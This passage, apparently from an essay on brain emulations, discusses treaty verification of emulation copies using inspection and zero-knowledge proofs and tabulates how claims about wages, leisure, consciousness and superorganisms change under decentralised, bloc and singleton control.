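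Joint inspection and better ways of sharing information could shorten the time before discovery. Assadi mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. A bloc might use one to show that its registered computers run no more copies than the treaty allows, without revealing what the copies do. Inspectors would still need to look for computers that the bloc had not registered.

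### How the claims change with who is in control

The table applies these results to the main evolutionary claims about emulations. "Blocs" means a few powers that have agreed on rules and can enforce them. If the powers have no such agreement, the first column applies to them too.

| Claim | Decentralised world | Blocs | Singleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages fall to subsistence | Likely if copying is free and hardware or another input stays scarce. No one can limit the number of workers everywhere. | Avoidable if the blocs cap copying and workers keep the value of their permits. | Depends on its rulers, who could limit copying or keep wages low to collect more for themselves. |
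| Work displaces leisure | Likely for short-lived copies. Less likely where rest and play improve the work. | Limited if rules protect leisure and the blocs stop cheats before they gain too much. | Avoidable through taxes and subsidies, but rulers who wanted more output could impose longer hours. |
| Consciousness disappears | Possible if unconscious parts can do the work more cheaply than whole minds. Nobody knows whether they can. | Delayed or avoided if inspectors can recognise the dangerous designs. | Avoidable if the rulers value consciousness and can tell which minds have it. |
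| Superorganisms predominate | Likely for short, standard tasks if devotion to the group gives an advantage that ordinary clans lack. Doubtful for work that needs long learning. | Rules could limit them in business, but governments would be tempted to use them as soldiers and inspectors. | Rulers could ban them elsewhere and still rely on them for police and administration. |
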